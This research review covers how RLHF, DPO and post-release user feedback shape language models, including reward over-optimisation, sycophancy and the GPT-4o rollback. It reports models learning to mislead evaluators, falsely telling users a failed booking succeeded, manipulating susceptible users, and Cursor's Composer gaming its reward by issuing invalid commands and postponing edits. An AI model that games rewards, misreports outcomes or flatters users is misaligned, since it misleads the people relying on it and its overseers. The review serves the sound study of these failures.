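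Xu and colleagues also cite evidence that people born with limited vision represent colour concepts much as sighted people do. These people probably learned some of this from language, which would mean that language conveys a good deal about how colours relate to one another. But they also have other senses and have lived among the things that others describe. Rating a colour correctly also does not show that someone knows what it looks like.

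### What training on images changes

Training on images probably helps models learn about what can be seen. GPT-4's ratings were generally closer to people's than GPT-3.5's, and the improvement was greatest on the scales most closely related to vision. Xu and colleagues measured how closely each scale was related to vision by correlating people's ratings on it with their ratings for sight. This correlation accounted for 70% of the variation in how much GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 across the scales, but only 26% for Gemini compared with PaLM.

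The models in each pair also differed in other ways, and Xu and colleagues say that the companies have released too little information to isolate the effect of images. The results for taste suggest that something besides images contributed. Taste had almost no correlation with sight in the human ratings, yet GPT-4 agreed with people on taste about as well as people agreed with each other, while GPT-3.5 did much worse.

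Training a model on images also doesn't help if the necessary context is missing when someone uses it. In Cheng and Cotterell's Mandarin test, the models trained on images received only the subtitle, though a picture of the scene might have shown whom the speaker was addressing.

Even a model that receives a picture may not connect it with what the model has learned from text. Engineers often build vision-language models by joining a vision network to a language model and training the combination on pictures paired with text. Gideoni and colleagues found that such a model could fail to recognise a concept that both parts had already learned, if the concept was missing from the paired data. They also cite work by Vo and colleagues showing that models have trouble counting the legs in pictures of altered animals, such as a chicken with three legs. The models can rely more on the fact that chickens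 usually have two legs than on the picture.

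## How human ratings change a model's answers

The purpose of training on human ratings is to make some of the answers a model could give more likely than others. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains this with the example of a misconception that half the population believes. A model should be able to recognise the misconception, but it should not assert it in half of its answers. Whether the training makes the model more reliable depends on what raters prefer and how strongly the training favours it.

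### From a rater's choice to a score

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is the standard example of RLHF. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how about 40 contractors first wrote example answers, which the engineers used to train GPT-3. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers shows which answer the rater preferred in each of six pairs.

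The engineers used these pairs to train a reward model, a language model altered so that it outputs a single number, r, for each answer. The Bradley-Terry formula connects these numbers to the raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

The predicted probability that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 1 gives the higher-reward answer 73%. Training lowers −log P for the answer that the rater chose. This loss has the same form as the pretraining loss, with the rater's choice in place of the next token, and neither loss has a term for truth. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The reward models predicted choices with 72% accuracy for contractors in their training data and 70% accuracy for other contractors.

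In the last stage, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to increase

average reward − β × KL

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. It is the average of log(new probability / starting probability) over the new model's answers. A larger penalty weight β keeps the model closer to the starting model. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards answers unlike any the raters judged, for which the reward model's scores are unreliable, or it could repeat the same few high-scoring answers.

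Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has the same objective but uses no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It trains the language model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

### How training magnifies a small preference

The best trade-off between reward and penalty has an exact solution, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β). For two answers, this means

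new odds = starting odds × exp((r_A − r_B) / β)

A model can respond to a user's mistaken belief by agreeing with it or correcting it. If raters prefer agreement 60% of the time, the reward gap is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. Dividing that gap by a penalty weight of 0.1 gives an exponent of 4.05, which multiplies the odds of agreeing by about 58. A model that initially gave both answers equally often would then agree 98% of the time. With a penalty weight of 1, it would agree 60% of the time, matching the raters' preference.

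This calculation assumes that there are only two possible answers, that raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, that the reward model learns their average preference exactly, and that training reaches the optimum. Real training meets none of these conditions fully. The starting odds also matter. A model that initially agreed once in a thousand answers would end up agreeing about 5% of the time, so a model that rarely makes a mistake before training has some protection.

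In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) extend the analysis to any number of answers. They prove that ideal training increases agreement with a false belief exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher for the starting model's answers that agree with the belief than for those that correct it. When β is small, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can push their average above that of the corrections, even if the reward model usually prefers corrections.

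To find out how often public reward models favour agreement, researchers added a user's wrong suggestion or challenge to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with the reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less common on the rest. Optimising for reward therefore strengthens whichever preference the reward model already has.

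Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the example above, subtracting 0.405 would return the odds to even. They prove that a penalty of the right size changes the trained model less than any other way of stopping training from increasing sycophancy. They did not test the penalty in training, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The method requires a program that detects agreement, and a strongly optimised model may learn to exploit the detector's errors.

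### When a higher score means a worse answer

A reward model only approximates what people prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model is trained too hard to satisfy that approximation. Human ratings were too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion weights instead. They treated its scores as true quality and had it label 100,000 comparisons. They then trained smaller reward models on these comparisons and optimised language models to score well on the smaller ones.

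As optimisation went on, the true score rose and then fell, although the smaller reward model's own score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b as constants that depend on the reward model, the true gain was close to

d × (a − b·d) when picking the best of n answers

d × (a − b·log d) with reinforcement learning

In the first case, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The researchers fitted this curve to experiments with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

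Part of the explanation is that an answer's score combines its quality with the reward model's error, so choosing the highest score also selects for error. But Gao and colleagues show that if the errors were random noise, quality would still rise, only more slowly than the score. For quality to fall, the errors must get worse as answers become more extreme. For example, a reward model that has compared answers of 100 and 300 words may have learned correctly that longer ones tend to be better, but the same rule could give a rambling answer of 3,000 words a very high score.

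Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak in true quality and delayed the fall that followed, but fewer than about 2,000 comparisons gave results barely better than chance. The KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It kept the model from moving too far from its starting point, but did not improve true quality at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

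Later work has made the role of data more precise. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a judge with 70 billion weights and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that training allows. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. Moving further from the starting model is useful only until K reaches about log M, and beyond that it risks over-optimisation. Data also runs into steeply diminishing returns. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. The formula fitted their experiments closely, but the judge was again a model, whose preferences may be more consistent than people's.

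DPO has the same problem even though it leaves out the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. It used GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality.

### Length and confidence

A surface feature is a property of an answer, such as its length or tone, that can win approval without making the answer correct. If raters favour such a feature even slightly, the reward model can learn to reward it, and the same arithmetic that magnified agreement can magnify this feature too. This could make headings and bullet points more common in a model's answers.

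The best-supported effect of human ratings is on the length of answers. Singhal and colleagues trained a model using a reward model built from votes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and its answers became longer and worse. Kabir and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with those on Stack Overflow and found that people approved flawed answers that were wordy. Hosking and colleagues found a similar effect for assertive answers. This matters for reliability because a model can sound assertive whether or not it has the relevant information.

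Removing one surface feature may not be enough to prevent over-optimisation. In the experiments with DPO, a correction for length changed how quality varied with distance from the starting model, but did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models kept closer to their starting point, relied more heavily on length, which is easier to learn than accuracy because it doesn't require knowing the subject.

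### What ratings improved

Still, RLHF can improve a model's answers. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. They also preferred InstructGPT in 73% of comparisons with a model trained only on example answers, so the ratings added to what the example answers had achieved. InstructGPT was better at attempting the right task and at obeying limits such as "Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less."

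Factual accuracy improved most clearly where raters could check it. A contractor can compare a summary with its source in a few minutes. On tasks like this, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time and the original GPT-3 41%. Some of that improvement may come from the example answers InstructGPT was also trained on, rather than from the ratings. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, most versions of InstructGPT also did better than GPT-3, but the smallest did slightly worse.

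InstructGPT still invented facts, accepted false premises and gave long, hedging answers to simple questions. It was no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias. RLHF also lowered its scores on some tests of reading comprehension and translation until the engineers mixed ordinary pretraining text back in. In other models, RLHF has weakened calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. The contractors' instructions may have contributed to InstructGPT's weaknesses. The contractors put helpfulness to the user first while producing training data, and prioritized truthfulness and avoiding harm only in the final evaluation.

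### More approval, but no more correct answers

When raters can't easily check answers, training may make the answers more convincing rather than more correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known solutions. In one, a model answered a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes with the passage to decide which option was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could run it on their own test cases.

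The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program, and paid them more for correct judgements. They did not tell the evaluators which model had produced an answer. For the reading task, the researchers tried a general reward model, based on votes from the chatbot comparison site Chatbot Arena, and a specific one, based on judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study showed that people mostly relied on a few simple tests.

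| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, specific | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model. After training with the specific reward model, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of answers, which is worse than chance. The evaluators were no less careful than before. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after it.

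The trained models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more plausible. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. One such program passed only 27% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58% but failed the evaluator's first test.

Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding answers that were actually correct. The models then answered correctly more often and misled evaluators far less often. This control suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

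Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute how much the experiment reveals about ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the training code cut the stories to 482 tokens. GPT-4o, which they used as a check, judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question, so the language model usually could not find the right answer. The reward models could not recognise the right answer because they did not receive the story at all.

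Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. This is good evidence that the missing text prevented the model from improving. But they repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation. They did not retrain the model on the programming task, where the code had cut off about a third of the problems.

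Wen and colleagues replied, in the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, that many companies shorten texts in training, and that withholding the story imitates the situation of real raters, who have no time to check long documents. This is a reasonable defense for the reward model, but less so for the language model, since a developer who wants correct answers would normally supply the text that contains them. The measured increase in wrong answers that people approved is still real, and it shows that RLHF can make a model more persuasive when the model lacks the information to be correct. Chandna and colleagues' result suggests that a model may learn to be correct when it has that information.

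Training a model on approval can produce misleading answers. This has happened in commercial systems that learned from their own users, including a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in an experiment. After RLHF, more than 80% of answers received the highest satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. In a simulated marketplace, four kinds of misleading language also became more common: empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims, and paltering (misleading people with statements that are literally true).

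A shopper may like a confident recommendation but regret it once the product arrives. *RLHS* (2025) therefore proposes that people rate an answer after seeing a simulation of its consequences, which gives them something like hindsight. The method can help only as far as the simulation predicts those consequences correctly.

### Sycophancy in the ratings

Raters may understandably like agreement, though it is a surface feature of an answer. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that sycophancy was common in five chatbots of the time. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A user's tentative suggestion of a wrong answer reduced accuracy by up to 27%. The chatbots also praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it.

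The researchers looked for the cause in 15,000 pairs of answers from a set of human ratings that Anthropic had published. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's views. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature affected the rater's choice when the others stayed the same. It predicted 71% of choices in new pairs, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same ratings. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

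No single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. But in the idealised calculation with a penalty weight of 0.1, a preference of just 56% turns even odds into 11 to 1. In practice the features compete. When Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the reward model behind Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. The selected answers were still less truthful than those selected using a version of the reward model whose prompt asked for truthful responses.

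But agreeing with a user is often right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid or doubtful ones. They used a language model to grade answers in three collections of human ratings: the one that Sharma and colleagues had studied, Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which has raters in five countries. For each collection, they took the share of pairs in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer and subtracted the share in which raters preferred the less agreeable one.

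| Answers compared | Anthropic's ratings | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| On valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| On invalid moral or personal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two collections, close to the 60% in the worked example. But much of this preference was for agreement with valid claims, so not all of it is bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weakens the simple account in which raters teach models to flatter. The large gap for invalid claims in Chatbot Arena shows that this account is still partly true for some ratings. Even ratings that favor justified agreement could cause trouble, because a reward model trained on them may learn to reward agreement in general. The researchers suggest recruiting more representative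 raters and balancing the data to include enough cases where the user needs correcting.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons a rater might prefer an answer that agrees with a false claim. The rater may find the answer kinder, or may share the misconception. If the second reason is common, sycophancy should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, but the researchers have not tested this prediction.

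Feedback also comes from language models, which many companies now use to judge answers against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with criteria that emphasised values such as supportiveness and social harmony, and compared it with models trained with criteria that played those values down. Emphasising the values raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points, although the researchers had chosen values likely to have this effect. Across 14 models, putting a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points without any training.

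### Sycophancy without a reward for agreement

Cheng and Reshidi (2026) argue in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* that sycophancy could arise even if nobody preferred agreement. In their mathematical model, a company advertises how reliable its chatbot is. The user doesn't know whether the chatbot is that reliable on a particular topic, and the company wants it to appear that it is.

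Suppose the user expects a figure of 100 and the chatbot's evidence points to 140. An honest estimate lies between the two:

estimate = 100 + w × (140 − 100)

The weight w is higher when the evidence is more reliable. With w at 0.9 the estimate is 136, and with w at 0.5 it is 120. Reliable chatbots therefore give bolder answers on average, and a less reliable one can look better by exaggerating, such as by answering 130 instead of 120. Cheng and Reshidi prove that exaggerating is the company's best policy if users check every answer with the same probability. More frequent checking reduces the exaggeration but never removes it.

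People may instead accept an answer that matches their expectations and check one that surprises them. Checking hurts the less reliable chatbot, because its answers tend to be further from the truth. That chatbot can avoid some checks by staying close to what the user believes, perhaps by answering 110. If checking increases steeply enough with surprise, every optimal policy includes some of these sycophantic answers.

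The theory also predicts that sycophancy will vary by topic. It should disappear when the chatbot is as reliable as advertised, and also when its evidence on a topic is almost worthless. Some differences between topics do exist, and theories based only on raters' tastes were not designed to explain them. Cheng and Reshidi cite a finding that models adopt a self-described expert's wrong answer more often in international law than in elementary mathematics. But that finding could have other explanations, such as models being more confident in arithmetic, and the paper has no data on which answers users check. The paper also assumes that the company chooses a policy for its chatbot's answers in advance and that users know the policy.

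Cheng and Reshidi regard their account as an addition to the one based on ratings, and both could apply at once. A rater who looks up only the surprising answers will catch more errors in answers that correct their beliefs than in answers that agree with them. This gives agreeing answers an advantage even if the rater doesn't like them any better. In that case, choosing raters with different tastes would help less than having raters check the answers they already believe.

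## What models learn from users after release

Unlike paid raters, who compare answers as a job, people who use a released chatbot are trying to get something done, and most of their feedback is a by-product. They click thumbs up or down, rephrase the question, say thank you, edit the result or close the window. These reactions don't change the model's weights until the company trains on them, and the company first has to decide what each one means.

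### What reactions record and leave out

| Reaction | How it can become training data | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down, or a heart | Labels the answer as good or bad, and a reward model learns to predict the label | The user's reasons, and the opinion of everyone who pressed nothing |
| Rephrasing or correcting | Counts against the previous answer, or guides a rewrite of it | Whether the user is right, and whether other people would want the same change |
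| Thanks or praise | Counts in favour of the previous answer | Whether the user checked the answer or was only being polite |
| Keeping, editing or deleting the result | Counts in favour of whatever the user keeps | Mistakes that nobody has found yet |
| Leaving | Counts for or against the conversation, if it counts at all | Whether the user was satisfied or gave up |

Feedback buttons produce clear labels, but users rarely press them. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that only about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's chatbot receive a heart. Written reactions are much more common. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every follow-up message in 108 real conversations, and in 73 of them the user's second message contained feedback on the first answer. Praise was rare. Labelling such messages automatically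 is unreliable. When GPT-4o-mini sorted them into six categories, such as praise, rephrasing and correction, its labels matched the researchers' 49% of the time.

Praise can also reward the wrong thing. In one of the two collections that Liu and colleagues studied, many of the users who praised a chatbot were encouraging it to carry out harmful requests. A correction may be right but apply only to the person who made it. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. They had a language model pick out the feedback that would apply to anyone asking the same question, and it kept 48%. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) proposes using personal feedback too, with a reward model that takes each user's history into account.

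### Tay, BlenderBot 3 and GPT-4o

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that was supposed to learn from the people it talked to. Users got it to post racist messages, partly by telling it to repeat them, and Microsoft took it down within a day. Meta was more cautious with BlenderBot 3, which it released in August 2022. Users of the public demonstration could mark an answer as bad and say why, and Meta later trained a successor, BlenderBot 3x, on their conversations. Within days of the release, journalists found that BlenderBot 3 repeated false claims about the 2020 American election. It had not learned these from users of the demonstration, because Meta had not yet trained it on their conversations.

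The best-documented failure came from users' ordinary approval, not mischief. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model for many of ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

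In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April 2025, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on the company's focus on short-term feedback. Three days later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, it wrote that the update had combined several changes, including fresher data, changes to how ChatGPT uses its memory of the user, and an additional reward based on thumbs up and thumbs down. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

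OpenAI's automated tests before the release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt "slightly" off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' response. That response was a poor safeguard because OpenAI measured it partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well on such a test whether or not its answers have improved.

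OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and let behavioural problems block a release even when the metrics looked good. It also promised to give testers' impressions more weight and, in some cases, to let volunteers try an update first. Neither account includes a comparison with the reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings removed, so it is uncertain how much of the sycophancy that reward caused.

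### More approval from users

Han and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind at Meta. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which messages would receive a heart, then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight this prediction had in the reward. Training also rewarded all three for helpfulness and safety. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

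| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The method improved its target measure, and its effect on real users was well beyond chance. The effect was small in absolute terms, as the share of messages with hearts rose 28%, from about 0.10% to 0.13%. A separate reward model, trained on paid raters' comparisons, produced the helpfulness score.

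The new versions were more cheerful and ended about half as many messages with a question. People often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as others to receive one. The version that gave hearts the most weight sometimes said goodbye to users who were still talking. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Han and colleagues had chosen hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active a week later. That is a reasonable business criterion, but it is little evidence of whether the answers were correct.

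Averages can also hide harm to a minority of users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a model with 8 billion weights on the approval of simulated users. In one setting, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users disliked hearing about the error, and the model learned to tell them the booking had gone through. In another, the researchers made only some users easy to influence. Even when these were 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from background information and encouraged them to make harmful choices, while it gave everyone else suitable advice.

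On standard tests for sycophancy, the trained models often scored no worse than before. Using another model to filter out bad conversations helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. The experiment shows that training on approval can produce manipulation, but not how often it would. Language models played the users, and the background information gave stronger clues about who was gullible than real people do.

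### Edits that improved coding tools

Programmers give more demanding feedback, because bad code causes them problems if they keep it. The company Cursor trains its coding models on what users do with the models' output. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report that a code-completion model made 21% fewer suggestions after this training, and users accepted its suggestions 28% more often.

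The acceptance rate can still mislead. GitHub optimised the original version of Copilot, its coding assistant, for the highest possible acceptance rate, but realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub explains in *The road to better completions* that it now also measures how much of each suggestion remains in the finished code.

Cursor used a similar measure in a live trial of Composer, a model that edits whole projects. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the trained version's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Cursor can train a new version of the model on users' reactions about every five hours.

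Composer also learned to avoid penalties without writing better code. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the rewards. The gains are modest and reported by the company itself, but they are based on real users' behaviour, which is a closer measure of success than a heart reaction. They don't prove that the code users kept was correct.

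### Learning from recorded conversations

Researchers outside the companies use public collections of real conversations. Liu and colleagues found answers that users had complained about and had GPT-4o-mini write new ones, either from the question alone or from the question and the complaint. They then trained older models on the new answers. With one model and one collection, including the complaints raised the score on a test of short questions from 6.38 to 6.86 out of 10. On a test of longer, more complex requests, it lowered the score from 28.0 to 23.4, below the model's score of 26.0 before any of this training. Liu and colleagues suggest that training a model to guess at unstated wishes may make it follow clear instructions less closely.

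Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, had more success with a method that needs no separate reward model. Suppose a user asks whether water is wet, yes or no, and the model replies "YES, water is wet." The user objects that the answer should have been one word. The researchers show the model this objection alongside the original question and measure how the probability of each token in its first reply changes:

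adjustment = log [P(token, given the objection) / P(token, without it)]

If a token's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the adjustment is about −1.6, and training makes that token less likely in future. The probability of "YES" stays the same while the probability of the superfluous words falls, so the model learns which part of the reply was at fault.

The researchers applied this to 14,000 conversations. A model with 8 billion weights improved on all five tests, by between 0.8 and 2.6 points. A model half that size gained 8.2 points on one test of general chat but lost 1.2 on difficult mathematics and coding, and two models from another family improved only slightly. The gains are encouraging because the users had been reacting to older models' answers, so their objections were a less direct guide to the new models' faults. The method depends on the model interpreting objections sensibly.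 If a user is wrong and the model would accept the objection, training can make the error last.

Poor measurement may also have made user feedback look less useful than it is. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had two models revise answers that real users had criticised. The larger model fixed 89% of the problems with the criticism and 70% without it, and the smaller one fixed 53% and 26%. The researchers then asked a strong language model to compare the two revisions in cases where only the one made with feedback had solved the problem. It chose that revision in only 34% of the larger model's cases and 54% of the smaller model's.

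The figures for real conversations are rough, because people's judgements of whether a problem had been fixed agreed only weakly with the automatic check. Agreement was high in a parallel experiment with planted errors, and feedback helped there too. But both experiments tested whether models could use feedback to revise an answer, which is easier than learning from it permanently.

### Learning every night

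All of these studies used large models or limited training. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested what happens when a small model learns from its own work every night for weeks. The models, with 0.6 or 1.7 billion weights, were small enough to run on a phone. Each day a model attempted 30 tasks, and a simulated user reacted. A judge then picked the attempts worth learning from, and overnight training made the model more likely to repeat them. Kongsilp ran 127 of these experiments, some for a year.

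In most runs the model had to find and buy products in a simulated online shop. Its score, from 0 to 100, measured how well its purchases matched 50 requests kept out of training, and started at about 13. Kongsilp compared several judges, usually in five runs each. The "separate reader" in the table is a second small model that processed the request and the user's reaction but not the attempt.

| Judge | Simulated users | Average score after 14 days |
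|---|---|---|
| True outcome | Plain-spoken | 63.2 |
| User's verdict, read without error | Plain-spoken | 41.6 |
| The model itself | Reactions not used | 27.0 |
| The model itself, with the user's words | Plain-spoken | 23.1 |
| None (no training) | – | 14.2 |
| Separate reader, version 1 | Plain-spoken | 39.7 |
| Separate reader, version 2 | Realistic | 22.5 |
| Separate reader, version 3 | Realistic | 45.1 |

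Models that judged their own work learned quickly at first, reaching an average of 55 after a week, and then lost most of that gain. In year-long runs, models that judged themselves using the user's words ended at an average of 5, while a model trained on true outcomes ended at 61.

The realistic users were often vague or polite about failure, which caused three of the five runs with the second reader to collapse. One shopper wanted loafers in size 6.5 for under $60. The model bought nothing, and the shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left. The reader gave this reaction the top score. Each of the three models learned from one to three such failures on the first night and scored 3 or less the next day. They never recovered, and at least 96% of all the attempts they learned from were failures.

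Kongsilp's third reader first checks whether a reaction gives a clear verdict. On recorded reactions, it mistook polite give-ups and complaints for success 1% of the time, compared with 15.8% for the second reader. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks but had fallen to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although no more than 10% of their lessons were failures. These four runs learned from only about two attempts a day, while the models trained on true outcomes learned from about 20. Too few lessons may explain the decline, but some earlier runs had kept their gains for two weeks with even fewer.

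A better reader can't help when the user doesn't know the outcome. Kongsilp also tested the models in customer service, where simulated customers could not see whether the agent had changed a booking or an order. The third reader interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures that customers had thanked the agent for. Over 30 days, the larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4%. Its success rate also fell when it learned from true outcomes, to 13%, perhaps because most of the successes came from airline tasks and the model got worse at other things. The difference was clearest on the airline tasks, where models trained on true outcomes finished at 35% and those trained on customers' reactions at 2%.

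Across 97 two-week runs in the shop, models tended to score lower at the end when failed attempts made up more of their lessons. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would be a perfectly reversed order, and −0.61 without the runs judged by true outcomes. Kongsilp points out that part of this is circular, because a collapsed model produces only failures to learn from. The first night is better evidence, since every model started at about the same level. In seven of the 20 runs with a separate reader, the model learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven runs ended with a score of 3 or below, compared with none of the other 13.

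How far this applies to other models is uncertain. The models learned little more in the shop than to complete a purchase. With true outcomes as the judge, they went from buying something on 19% of the test tasks to 99%, but the products they bought matched the requests no better than before. A few examples can teach or undo a single habit like this, but broader knowledge in a larger model may be harder to damage. The judges also differed in more than accuracy, since the model got a second try at rejected purchases with every judge except the true outcome.

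### Whether users notice

User feedback would correct sycophancy if users noticed it and marked it down. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had 24 students with little machine learning experience debug two programs, each with a different chatbot. One chatbot supported their misconceptions and the other corrected them. The two were designed to behave alike when a student had no misconception.

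With the agreeable chatbot, the students corrected fewer mistaken beliefs, relied more on unhelpful advice and did significantly worse at the task. Yet they rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they had noticed no difference. The sample was small, but there is good reason to expect this result, because a beginner who could tell when a chatbot was endorsing a misconception would probably not hold it.

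Users may give higher ratings to the worse adviser. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied people who discussed personal conflicts with a chatbot. Those who got sycophantic answers became less willing to repair the relationship, but they rated the answers more highly and trusted the chatbot more.

Some users do notice sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed discussions on Reddit's ChatGPT forum, where people complained of extravagant praise, compared answers from different chatbots, and found that the chatbot changed its position when they reworded a question. One user proposed deliberately bad business ideas, and the chatbot endorsed them all. The researchers found these posts by searching for words related to flattery,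 so they can't show what proportion of users notice. Gushing praise is also easier to spot than quiet agreement with a mistake, and Bo and colleagues had designed their two chatbots to be similar in tone.

### Accepting the right corrections

A user who notices a mistake can correct it in the conversation if the model accepts the correction. The model has to accept some corrections to be useful to someone with better information, but accepting all of them is sycophantic. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (October 2026) that current models have trouble separating sycophancy from justified updating.

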